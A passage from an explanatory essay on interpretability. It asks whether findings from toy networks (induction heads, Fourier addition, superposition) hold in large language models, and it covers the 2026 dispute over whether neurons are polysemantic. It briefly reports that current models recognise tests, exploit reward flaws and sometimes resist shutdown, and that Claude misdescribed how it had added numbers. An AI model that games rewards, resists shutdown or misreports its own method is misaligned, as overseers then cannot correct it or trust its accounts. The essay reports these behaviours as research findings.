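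When they ablated attention heads in the small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning turned out to come from induction heads. They had no such ablations for the large models. They also had only about 15 snapshots from the training of each large model, compared with 200 for each small one, so it is less telling that two changes fell in the same interval. Their own ratings of the evidence reflect this:

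| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The alternative that Olsson and colleagues found most compelling was that models learn a general ability to combine heads across layers during this period. Larger models have more heads, so they might form useful combinations that small models cannot, and these could account for much of the improvement.

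The definition of an induction head also changed between the small and the large models. Elhage and colleagues had identified induction heads by their mechanism, but Olsson and colleagues could not analyse the weights of large models this way, so they counted a head as an induction head if it behaved like one on repeated random sequences. Different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a second mechanism, in which the earlier head passes on the position of the previous "Mrs" and the later head moves one place forward from there.

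Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, ran ablations on 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which carry a prompt's function vector. Their main test was few-shot learning. Each prompt contained ten worked examples of a task, and the model had to answer an eleventh.

Induction heads and function-vector heads each tend to score fairly high on the test for the other type. Yin and Steinhardt therefore excluded the top 2% of function-vector heads when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads this way did about as much damage as ablating random heads, while ablating function-vector heads did much more. In the smallest model the two types mattered about equally, and the difference grew with model size.

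Some earlier ablations had suggested the opposite. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reports ablating the 1% or 3% of heads with the strongest induction behaviour and comparing the results with those of ablating random heads in the same layers. This control rules out that any head in those layers would have mattered as much, but it doesn't rule out that the selected heads also carried function vectors. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that earlier studies attributed the effects of this overlap to induction heads.

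They also used Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected this measure more than function-vector heads did, although the gap between the two kinds of head narrowed as models grew. The disagreement is therefore partly about what "in-context learning" means. A model can predict the later parts of a text better just by copying repeated names and phrases, but inferring a task from ten examples requires something more abstract.

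Other studies suggest that larger or more complete models have more than one way to use context. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), ablating all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on a synthetic prediction task. A model with 3 billion parameters became much worse but stayed above chance. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examines eight small open models and finds strong induction heads in all of them. Ablating the top head significantly reduced copying in three models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Ablating the MLP block in the same layer did at least as much damage as ablating the head, which an experiment on an attention-only transformer could not have shown because such a model has no MLP blocks.

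Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads started out as induction heads during training, and that none changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one. If so, a fully trained small model may resemble a large model early in its training.

The finding that transformers develop induction heads has held up very well across model sizes. The claim that these heads are the main source of in-context learning holds for small attention-only models, but not for few-shot learning in large models. The fourth premise is false in that case because the larger models had a better solution.

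### Addition

The network that learned addition modulo 113 represented numbers as angles on circles and added them by rotation. Language models might do ordinary sums the same way. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*. They fine-tuned GPT-2-XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, on questions such as "Put together 15 and 93", with numbers up to 260. It answered 99.74% of the test questions correctly.

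When they rewrote the outputs of the model's layers as sums of waves, a few short waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. There were also long waves, which rise and fall slowly over the whole range of numbers. In the example, the long waves favour all answers near 108. A wave with period 2 favours even numbers, and one with period 10 can favour 98, 108 and 118. Together they single out 108.

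To check that the model relied on these waves, the researchers removed the long or the short ones from different parts of the network and measured its accuracy:

| Waves removed | From attention layers | From MLP layers | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Short | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers mainly estimate the size of the answer, and the attention layers mainly determine its exact value. The model's errors are consistent with this. Without the long waves in the MLP layers, it was typically wrong by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. It was wrong by less than 6 without the short waves in the attention layers.

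Zhou and colleagues then trained the same architecture from scratch on the same sums. It reached only 94.44% accuracy and showed no sign of the short waves, and its estimates were often off by one. GPT-2-small, a smaller model, reached 53.95% from scratch. When it started with the pretrained model's number embeddings and everything else was trained from random weights, it reached 100% with each of five seeds. The embeddings already contained the short waves, which the pretrained model had learned from ordinary text.

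This result complicates the simple inference from toy to large model. The toy probably formed waves because sums modulo 113 wrap around. Ordinary sums do not, and a network trained from scratch only on them formed no waves. The language model has waves for another reason, most likely because last digits repeat every ten numbers in the decimal system. The hypothesis from the toy was therefore a good guide to what the large model contains, even though the premise of shared conditions was false. The network trained from scratch was as large as the pretrained one, so it lacked waves because of its training data, not its size.

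Zhou and colleagues found similar waves in two other language models that they had prompted without fine-tuning. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, they could examine only the answers. Between 87% and 100% of these models' errors were multiples of 10, which is consistent with the same mechanism but doesn't establish it.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) makes the stronger claim that three language models use the Clock algorithm from the toy network. On this account, a model represents each number as a helix, combining a straight line for the number's size with circles for its remainders. MLP layers in the middle of the model turn the helices for a and b into a helix for a + b, and later layers read the answer from it. At some layers, a nine-parameter formula for the helix fitted the activations better than a general-purpose fit with 27 dimensions.

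The study treats the helix for a + b as compelling evidence for the Clock. It is good evidence that the models represent the sum in this form, but weaker evidence about how they compute it, because networks that use the Pizza algorithm also end up with waves in a + b. And in the toy network, attention heads multiplied the waves together, whereas in the large models MLP layers do most of the computation. "Clock" in the large models thus refers to a similar representation, computed mostly by different components.

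Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku without assuming that the model used waves. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they replaced the model's MLP layers with a more interpretable substitute and traced which features led to an answer. For 36 + 59, one path estimated the sum, while another worked out the last digit with features that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. The two paths combined to give 95.

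This looks like a table of memorised digit sums, which is compatible with a trigonometric description. Any pattern that depends only on a number's last digit repeats every ten numbers, so it is a constant plus waves with periods of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and 2. Four of these are the periods that stood out in GPT-2-XL. The division between rough size and exact digit also matches. The toy network had no estimate of size, since 112 and 0 are neighbours when sums wrap around.

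When asked how it had added the numbers, Claude described the carry-the-1 method taught in school, which was not the method it had used. The toy model could not have prepared anyone for this result, because a network that only outputs sums cannot misdescribe its own method.

### What small models keep forgetting

In both cases so far, the small model had learned the task. Often it has not, even when its training data contain examples. Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, investigated why. They started from a standard formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data:

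L(N, D) = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β

With unlimited data, the last term disappears but A/N^α remains. A small model therefore ends up with a higher loss than a sufficiently large one, however long it trains. We can't tell from the formula which part of the data the small model fails to learn.

For this, Huang and colleagues used a toy in the representational sense, a mixture of linear regression tasks that a network has to solve with N shared dimensions. They proved that the best network keeps the N features with the highest utility:

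utility of a feature = frequency of its task × importance of the feature within the task

Suppose that a common task makes up 95% of the data and a rare one 5%, and that the features of each task have importance 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, 1/25 and so on. If a feature's utility is its importance multiplied by its task's share of the data, the first five features of the common task have utilities of 0.95, 0.238, 0.106, 0.059 and 0.038, and the most useful feature of the rare task has a utility of 0.05. A network with four dimensions uses all of them for the common task and learns nothing about the rare one. A network with five also learns the first feature of the rare task. The smaller network could have solved the rare task if it had been trained only on that task.

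The theory describes the end of training, but the researchers also studied how networks get there. They withheld the rare task for a number of steps and then presented many examples at once, keeping its overall frequency the same. Narrow networks learned something from each batch but lost it while training on the common tasks, whereas wide networks kept part of it and built on it the next time. Once a network has learned the common tasks well, those tasks produce only weak updates, which no longer overwrite everything else.

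To see whether this holds for language models, Huang and colleagues trained OLMo models with 4 million, 20 million, 300 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They mixed in two artificial tasks that the rest of the text was unlikely to contain. In both, two tokens from a random set of 100 determine a third. One task was to compare the two tokens according to a hidden order, and the other was modular addition. Each task had 10,000 possible examples, and the researchers kept half for testing. They varied how often the task examples appeared, from roughly a thousand in every batch to one in every ten batches.

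The larger models learned the tasks at much lower frequencies than the smaller ones, and they also answered pairs they had not seen. Models went from memorising modular addition to generalising only if they were larger and saw it relatively often. Models also did worse when they received 100 comparison examples every 100 batches than when they received one in each batch.

The researchers then measured how much the updates from ordinary text interfered with the neurons that perform the comparison. They calculated the cosine similarity between the direction in which the task would change these neurons and the updates from all other text, where 0 means no overlap. The similarity was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the 20-million-parameter model and averaged less than 0.0001 (± 0.02) in the billion-parameter model. In the small model, unrelated text kept disturbing the neurons used for the task.

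These experiments are unusually informative because Huang and colleagues kept the data the same while varying model size. They note that they did not test larger or overtrained models, or extreme frequencies. The smallest model had half as many layers as the others, so its results do not reflect width alone.

Nanda and colleagues' small transformer learned modular addition when it was trained on nothing else, but the smaller OLMo models, with many times as many parameters, failed to learn it as a rare task among ordinary text. So a toy language model's lack of a mechanism is poor evidence that large models lack it too. And if a toy learns a mechanism from a single task, a language model of the same size might not. Huang and colleagues suggest that making a task more frequent can be more efficient than making the model larger, and a researcher who wants a small model to learn something rare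 can also do this.

Modular addition also gives a more encouraging result. Huang and colleagues looked in their OLMo models for the waves known from toy networks, and found them in the models that had learned the task. The large models learned the same features as the toy networks when their training data included the same task.

Models of different sizes also seem to learn tasks in a similar order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares when various models reach a fixed level of performance on around 100 tasks. The average rank correlation between two models was 0.86, where 1 means an identical order. It was 0.91 between Pythia models with 1.4 and 12 billion parameters, and 0.72 between the smaller Pythia model and an OLMo model with 13 billion parameters. All of these models are far larger than a toy model, and two models can learn tasks in the same order but perform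 them in different ways. Still, the similarity suggests that a smaller model is a reasonable guide to what a larger one learns first.

### Is a toy the right place to start?

In December 2022, Neel Nanda argued in *The Case for Analysing Toy Language Models* that small transformers trained on ordinary text are much easier to reverse engineer than large ones, and that some of what researchers learn from them also holds in large models. His main example was induction heads. Later evidence supports his claim that they exist in large models, but gives less support for their importance there.

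Three years later, the Google DeepMind team that Nanda leads advised most interpretability researchers to start with settings that resemble important aspects of future systems, such as reasoning models or deployed models that deceive their users. The team aims to help artificial general intelligence turn out well, through work that proves useful within about ten years. Its recommended settings exclude toy models, tiny language models such as GPT-2 Small, and models deliberately trained to have some property (also called model organisms). The team thinks it is too easy to end up studying "weird quirks that will not generalise" in these models. It doesn't rule such projects out, but wants them to have a more convincing link to a real problem.

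The team argues in part that current models now recognise tests, exploit flaws in their reward and sometimes resist being shut down, so researchers no longer need toy versions of these behaviours. It was also disappointed by the progress of attempts, including its own, to reverse engineer networks completely.

But a current frontier model has a fidelity gap too, because the team ultimately wants to understand future models. It acknowledges that these will differ from today's in many ways and that nobody can study them directly. Inferring from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a system several years ahead requires the same four premises. The gap is probably smaller in most respects, particularly for later training and behaviour. But researchers can seldom retrain a frontier model under different conditions, so they have less evidence about why it has a given mechanism. The team's advice is hard to dispute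 for questions about behaviour that only large models show, though small models still have the advantage for questions about which conditions produce a mechanism.

Some defenders of basic research object to the whole approach. One commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that nobody can say in advance how the most important discoveries will be useful, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying. The post concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest insights and that some of the field should pursue it. The team members disagree about how much of the field should, but they expect too many researchers to choose it anyway because it is appealing.

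Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, defend simple systems on different grounds. They compare neural networks simple enough to solve exactly with the hydrogen atom, which physicists also use to develop intuition for more complicated cases. They see these networks as one of several signs that a general theory of how networks learn is emerging. If such a theory were well confirmed, toy models would become embedded in Reutlinger and colleagues' sense, and researchers could calculate which simplifications matter instead of checking each finding separately, but for now this is a hope. Simon and colleagues also expect a theory of realistic deep learning to break down in many small or handcrafted cases, which may include some of the toy models used in interpretability research.

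### Findings that need no transfer

Some conclusions from small models do not depend on what large models do, because a single counterexample refutes a general claim. The Clock and Pizza networks refute the claim that a task determines the algorithm a network learns, and Vafa and colleagues' orbit model refutes the claim that accurate prediction requires learning the underlying process.

Othello-GPT is an existence proof that next-token prediction can produce a model of something the training data never describe. Previously, someone could have called this impossible in principle. The experiment doesn't show how often this happens in language models or what those models represent.

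Researchers can overstate a result from a small model by turning it into a claim about large ones. A single synthetic dataset on which an autoencoder reconstructs its input well but misses the true features is enough to show that good reconstruction does not guarantee finding them. Showing that autoencoders trained on Claude have missed the true features would require evidence from Claude. When a method fails on a small model, the failure counts against using it on a large one only if the small model really is easier for that method.

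Toy models can also supply vocabulary and hypotheses, though researchers then have to test the hypotheses separately in large models. Others had described induction heads in a two-layer model, so Yin and Steinhardt could ask whether these heads drive few-shot learning in a model with 7 billion parameters. The answer was largely no, but they knew which heads to ablate because of the earlier work.

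## Superposition: a toy-model explanation and the dispute over large models

Superposition is harder to check for than induction heads, which researchers can look for in any model because they know how such a head behaves. Superposition is a claim about how many features a network represents, and nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by inventing the features. They trained tiny networks to compress a list of features into fewer numbers and restore it, then checked how many features the networks had recovered.

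### Compressing a list of features

The input is a vector x with n entries, each of which stands for one feature. In a vision model this might be a floppy ear, and in a language model a mention of a particular famous person. A program sets each entry to zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise draws a number between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter vector h with m entries and then uses the same weights in reverse to restore it:

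h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction in which the network stores one feature. The bias b is a list of constants, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training minimises the loss

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, so mistakes on important features cost more.

A network with m dimensions can keep m features separate by storing them at right angles. It can store more only if some directions overlap, and then an active feature makes others look slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues call this interference. They also trained a linear version of the network, without the ReLU, which always kept the m most important features and dropped the rest.

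### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case has two equally important features, one dimension and no bias, and is simple enough to work out by hand. Each feature is active with probability p = 1 − S. An active feature's value is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, so its square averages 1/3, and the overall average of xᵢ² is p/3.

One option is to store only x₁, with the weights (1, 0). The network then restores x₁ perfectly and always outputs 0 for x₂, which gives a loss of p/3.

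The other option is to store both features with opposite signs, using the weights (1, −1). Then h = x₁ − x₂, and the outputs are

x₁′ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

x₂′ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is inactive, the outputs are 0.8 and 0, which is correct. Errors occur only when both features are active. With x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the outputs are 0.5 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two inputs. The square of the smaller of two random numbers is 1/6 on average, so the two squared errors add up to 1/3 on average. Both features are active with probability p², so the loss is p²/3.

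Sharing the dimension therefore gives p times the loss of dropping one feature, so if each feature is active a tenth of the time, the loss is ten times smaller. This reduction depends on the ReLU. Without it, an x₁ of 0.8 would produce an output of −0.8 for x₂, and the loss from sharing would be 2p/3, twice the loss from dropping a feature.

A bias makes dropping a feature less costly. Instead of always outputting 0 for x₂, the network can output its average value, p/2, which lowers the loss to p/3 − p²/4. This helps a lot when features are common and hardly at all when they are rare:

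| Probability p that a feature is active | Store one feature, no bias | Store one feature, with bias | Store both, no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.083 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | 0.167 | 0.104 | 0.083 |
| 0.1 | 0.0333 | 0.0308 | 0.0033 |
| 0.01 | 0.00333 | 0.00331 | 0.00003 |

Even compared with a network that has a bias, storing both features gives a lower loss whenever p is below 4/7, or about 57%. The exact crossover is slightly higher, because a bias can also slightly reduce the loss of the network that stores both.

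Unequal importance also changes the calculation. If x₂ is only a tenth as important as x₁, dropping it adds little to the loss, while storing it still disturbs x₁ whenever both are active. Without a bias, storing both gives a lower loss than dropping x₂ only if p is below about 18%.

### Pairs and pentagons

Elhage and colleagues found the same trade-off in larger networks. In one experiment they compressed 20 features into five dimensions, with each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When every feature was always active, the network stored the five most important ones, just as the linear network did. As sparsity increased, it stored more features. The less important ones shared dimensions first, in pairs with opposite directions, and the most important ones followed. A network that compressed 80 features into 20 dimensions showed much the same pattern.

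Other arrangements replaced the pairs when features became sparser still. With five features and two dimensions, the network could arrange the directions as a regular pentagon, which causes a kind of interference that opposite pairs avoid. Each direction is 72 degrees from its two neighbours and 144 degrees from the other two. If one feature is active with strength 1 and all directions have length 1, the five values before the bias and the ReLU are 1, 0.31, 0.31, −0.81 and −0.81. The ReLU removes the negative values but leaves the two false signals of 0.31. A bias of −0.31 removes those too, and longer weight vectors can bring the correct output back up to 1. However, the network then misses the feature altogether when its strength is below 0.31.

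The toy networks could also do simple calculations, such as taking absolute values, on features in superposition. This led Elhage and colleagues to the bolder hypothesis that real networks noisily simulate much larger networks in which every feature has its own neuron.

### What the toy model takes for granted

Because Elhage and colleagues generated the features, they could check directly that the trained networks represented more features than they had dimensions. The experiments establish that superposition can arise in ordinary training and that it can reduce the loss. The researchers knew of no earlier work that had shown this unambiguously.

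They also had to assume that the data contain more features than the network has dimensions and that these features are sparse. The basic experiments also assume that features are independent, and the two-feature case shows why this matters. If both features are active together with probability q, making them share a dimension produces a loss of q/3. For independent features, q is p², where p is the probability that each feature is active. For features that always occur together, q is p, and sharing produces the same loss as dropping one feature. For features that never occur together, sharing produces no loss. Language has examples close to both extremes, since "Barack" and "Obama" often appear together while Korean text and recipes in English rarely do.

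The entries of h are also not neurons. Elhage and colleagues explain that asking what a single entry means only makes sense if the architecture sets that entry apart from other directions, as a ReLU applied to each entry does. They call this a privileged basis. The simplest toy model applies no ReLU to h, so rotating h and the weights together can leave the outputs unchanged. That model shows that features can outnumber dimensions, but explaining why neurons respond to several unrelated things requires networks with a privileged basis, which Elhage and colleagues also studied. They said it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

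### From 512 neurons to Claude

If language models store features the way the toy does, it should be possible to undo the compression. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do so. An autoencoder takes a vector of activations a, which corresponds to h in the toy model, and computes a longer list f, which corresponds to x:

f = ReLU(W₁a + b₁)

a′ = W₂f + b₂

Training minimises |a − a′|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …). The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second pushes most entries in f to zero.

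In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons that they had trained on ordinary text for the purpose. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and HTTP requests. The autoencoder expressed the neurons' activations in terms of more than 4,000 features, many of which seemed to respond to one recognisable thing, such as Hebrew text or DNA sequences. Using a one-layer model helped because its MLP output goes straight to the unembedding, so the researchers could work out which next tokens each feature made more likely.

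In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to a deployed model, Claude 3 Sonnet. Lee's *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts* (2024) reports that the features found ranged from immunology to coding errors. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When the researchers added its vector to the model's internal representation of every word, Claude brought up the bridge whatever the user asked. This is causal evidence that the vector affects what the model writes about, but it does not show that the dictionary contains all the features or that the model uses these features in its computation. Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic identified millions of features in a single layer but acknowledged that mapping representations was not enough to explain all the model's calculations.

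Doubts about the method grew over the next year. In a 2024 comment in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq estimated how much worse a language model performs when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations at one layer. By his estimate, the model typically predicted text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The usual measures understated this because they reported the increase in loss on a linear scale. An increase from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0, since low losses are much harder to reach. Neel Nanda agreed in a reply, but added that it is hard to find the right curve for converting loss into computing power.

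Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts further disappointments from 2024 and 2025. Different teams obtained different features from the same model. Features that had seemed precise turned out to be vague. One labelled "God" might respond to any awe-inspiring text, or to text with no apparent connection. For practical tasks such as lie detection, features generally did no better than simpler methods. In 2025, Mueller and colleagues' benchmark and Heap and colleagues' experiments with random networks gave more reasons for doubt.

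These results count against sparse autoencoders more than against superposition. A network's features could be in superposition even if the autoencoder recovers the wrong ones, as happened with synthetic data. But much of the case for autoencoders was that neurons were too tangled to study directly. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) questioned that too in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, finding that circuits made of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits made of autoencoder features.

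### A second look at the cat and car neuron

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published a much broader challenge, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He had co-written *Zoom In*, which introduced many researchers to polysemantic neurons, and had started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically. He argues that he and others misread the early evidence, but presents the essay as informal research and a working hypothesis.

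The best-known polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape shared by both. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while round shapes have the opposite effect. Because it is easy to find something that cats and cars share, a good description should also predict how the neuron responds to other images. Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, the new version clarifies that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape connects them.

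*Zoom In* had also described a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across several dog neurons, and interpreted this as the network storing the feature in superposition for later neurons to recover. Cammarata says that no later neuron reads that combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

Cammarata also trained new versions of InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret. When he added architectural improvements that help deep layers learn, but kept the size and training data the same, he judged 99% to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. He then varied the size of the network by a factor of 300. He reports that neurons in the smaller networks represented broader categories, such as cars in general, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular kinds of car. If superposition were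 at work, one would expect the smaller networks to combine unrelated things for lack of room.

He offers an alternative explanation for most of the remaining mixtures, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron acquires new responses related to its earlier ones. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think its responses were unrelated.

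The retrained networks are good evidence that at least some polysemanticity came from poor architecture, because Cammarata changed the architecture but kept the data and size fixed. They are weaker evidence about language models, which must handle a far greater variety of rare subjects than an image classifier does.

### How many neurons have one meaning?

Cammarata's figures for language models drew the most attention. The 2023 OpenAI project had found about 1.7% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable by its most generous measure. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, he now estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In models such as Qwen, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, so it can be strongly negative as well as strongly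 positive.

The two percentages differ in almost everything that affects the count:

- GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B are different models, with different architectures and training data.
- The older figure counts neurons and the newer one counts poles. A neuron that does one thing when positive and something unrelated when negative would have two clean poles.
- The 2023 score measured how well an automatically written explanation predicted a neuron's activations. The new audit asks whether a pole has one main job, and allows small related offshoots.
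- The tools for generating explanations have improved greatly.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, also warns that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. A better comparison is between old and new results for GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata, using current AI tools, judged about 70% of 500 neurons sampled at random from the model's 307,200 to have one main meaning. The sampling error is about four percentage points either way. The neurons are the same, so the increase from 1.7% must come from better tools and a different standard. The two figures alone don't show how much each contributed.

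In a footnote, Cammarata says that the share of poles that are not arbitrary mixtures depends on the cutoff for weak activations and on what counts as a single thing. For example, a neuron that responds strongly to Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with him, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. If only strong activations count, he puts the share closer to 97%, though from relatively small samples. He advises readers to treat any single score as a rough guide.

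The median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* had scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. This was a different test on a different model. That model had only 512 neurons for all the subjects in its training text, so its shortage of neurons was probably more severe than Qwen3-32B's. If so, the toy language model gave researchers an exaggerated picture of how entangled features are in large models.

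### Nanda's reply and other objections

Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. He thinks Cammarata's definition of a single-meaning neuron is too loose, and several of the essay's examples still look polysemantic to him.

The disagreement is partly about what to call the same observations. Researchers can agree that a neuron responds to "diy" and "do it yourself", or to cats and cars, and still disagree about whether this is one feature with offshoots or two features. The choice matters in practice because a safety researcher may need to know whether a cat or a car activated the neuron, and a description that covers both is not specific enough. The researcher then has to look at other neurons too, which is the kind of work that autoencoders were supposed to make unnecessary.

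Nanda also doubts that understanding most of what each neuron does would give a complete picture. Hindustan Times reports a deliberately absurd example in which a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, describing each one on its own would leave out what later layers do with combinations of them.

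*Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises coverage by *MIT Technology Review*, reports two more sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internal workings. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because someone can know what makes each neuron fire and still be unable to explain how billions of weights produce an answer.

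### Testing neurons in larger models

On 10 November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published a companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which each token passes through only some of the MLP blocks.

They first tested how much weak activations matter by ablating the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass through the model, which raised the loss by 2.9%. This supports Cammarata's decision to focus on strong activations, because the model mostly depends on them. But Bushnaq's warning about autoencoders also applies to neurons. A few per cent of loss can represent a lot of training, and removing weak activations could damage a rare ability while barely changing the average loss.

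Next, they grouped each neuron's activations into "modes" according to which other neurons cause them and which neurons use them. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of the neuron's causal effect. Defining a neuron's meaning by its role in the network is better than asking whether the texts look alike to a person. It answers part of Nanda's complaint about loose definitions, although researchers still have to decide when two roles are similar enough to count as one mode.

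Finally, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron, and the researchers tested how much it predicted. From the description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is seldom related to the description, so a description that omits a rare second meaning could still pass. In a harder test, the researchers ablated the neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones predicted from the description, which repaired 73% of the repairable damage. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

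Researchers outside Goodfire have reached related conclusions by studying how neurons affect the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a post for Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B that is active for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the token "John" more likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is evidence against a simple version of superposition, in which a neuron shared by two unrelated features might be expected to push the output towards both whenever it was active, leaving other neurons to cancel the wrong one.

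*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) looks for groups of neurons that are sufficient for a prediction. In one example, the researchers kept six neurons, along with four that are always active, and removed all other MLP computation in the six layers concerned. The model's predictions hardly changed, with a median KL divergence of 0.053 (KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and 0 means they are identical). For many prompts, however, the method found no such group, either because the computation involves many neurons or because the method missed the right ones. Superposition could still be at work in these cases.

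### Which claim is in dispute?

Three claims are easy to confuse: that the toy model's results are correct, that real networks meet its conditions, and that superposition explains polysemantic neurons.

Cammarata's evidence about Qwen does not change the toy model's results, which follow from arithmetic. When features are sparse and independent and there are too few dimensions to give each its own, storing two features with opposite signs lowers the loss.

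It is harder to say whether real networks meet the conditions, partly because the answer may differ between parts of the same network. Each layer of GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons, which all write to a residual stream of 1,600 dimensions. If Cammarata is right that 70% of the neurons in a layer have one main meaning, that is about 4,480 neurons. Unless most of them repeat each other's meanings, their directions in the residual stream have to overlap. Having many neurons with one main meaning is therefore compatible with superposition in the residual stream, and may even require it.

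*Complete or Sparse* (2026) examines in theory how the number of neurons affects what each one represents, using data generated from a few active variables at a time and neurons that cannot be negative. The best solution gives each variable its own neuron if there are enough neurons, and otherwise spreads the variables across many of them. On this account, the toy-model explanation and Cammarata's view could both be correct, but for different networks. But nobody can count the features in a language model without first deciding what counts as one, and a network with too few neurons can always use broader categories, as Cammarata says his small vision models did.

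The essay mainly disputes the claim that superposition explains why neurons seem polysemantic. Cammarata lists several other possible causes, including poor tools, poor explanations, poor learning and recursive generalization. To choose between these and superposition, researchers need experiments whose results would differ depending on the cause.

Two such experiments require training from scratch. In the first, researchers would train the same network with several seeds. Under superposition, it matters little which unrelated features share a neuron, as long as they rarely occur together, so cats might share a neuron with cars in one copy and with umbrellas in another. If neurons instead group things by real similarities, the same combinations should recur across copies. Researchers could also train language models of several widths on the same text, as Cammarata did with images, and see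 whether neurons in the narrow models represent broader categories or arbitrary mixtures.

The people who judge the neurons should not know which model each neuron comes from. The study also needs a control for the judges' ability to find a shared meaning in unrelated texts. For instance, researchers could combine half of the example texts from one neuron with half from another and present them as examples from a single neuron. If judges often found one main meaning in these mixtures too, finding one in 90% of real neurons would be weak evidence about the network.

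## What training costs, and what cheap runs buy

To find out why neurons look polysemantic, researchers would have to train the same network many times, with different seeds and widths. They can easily afford these runs for a network that adds numbers, and sometimes for a small language model, but not for anything close to a frontier model.

### Six operations per weight and token

A simple rule gives the approximate amount of arithmetic in a training run:

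operations ≈ 6 × N × D

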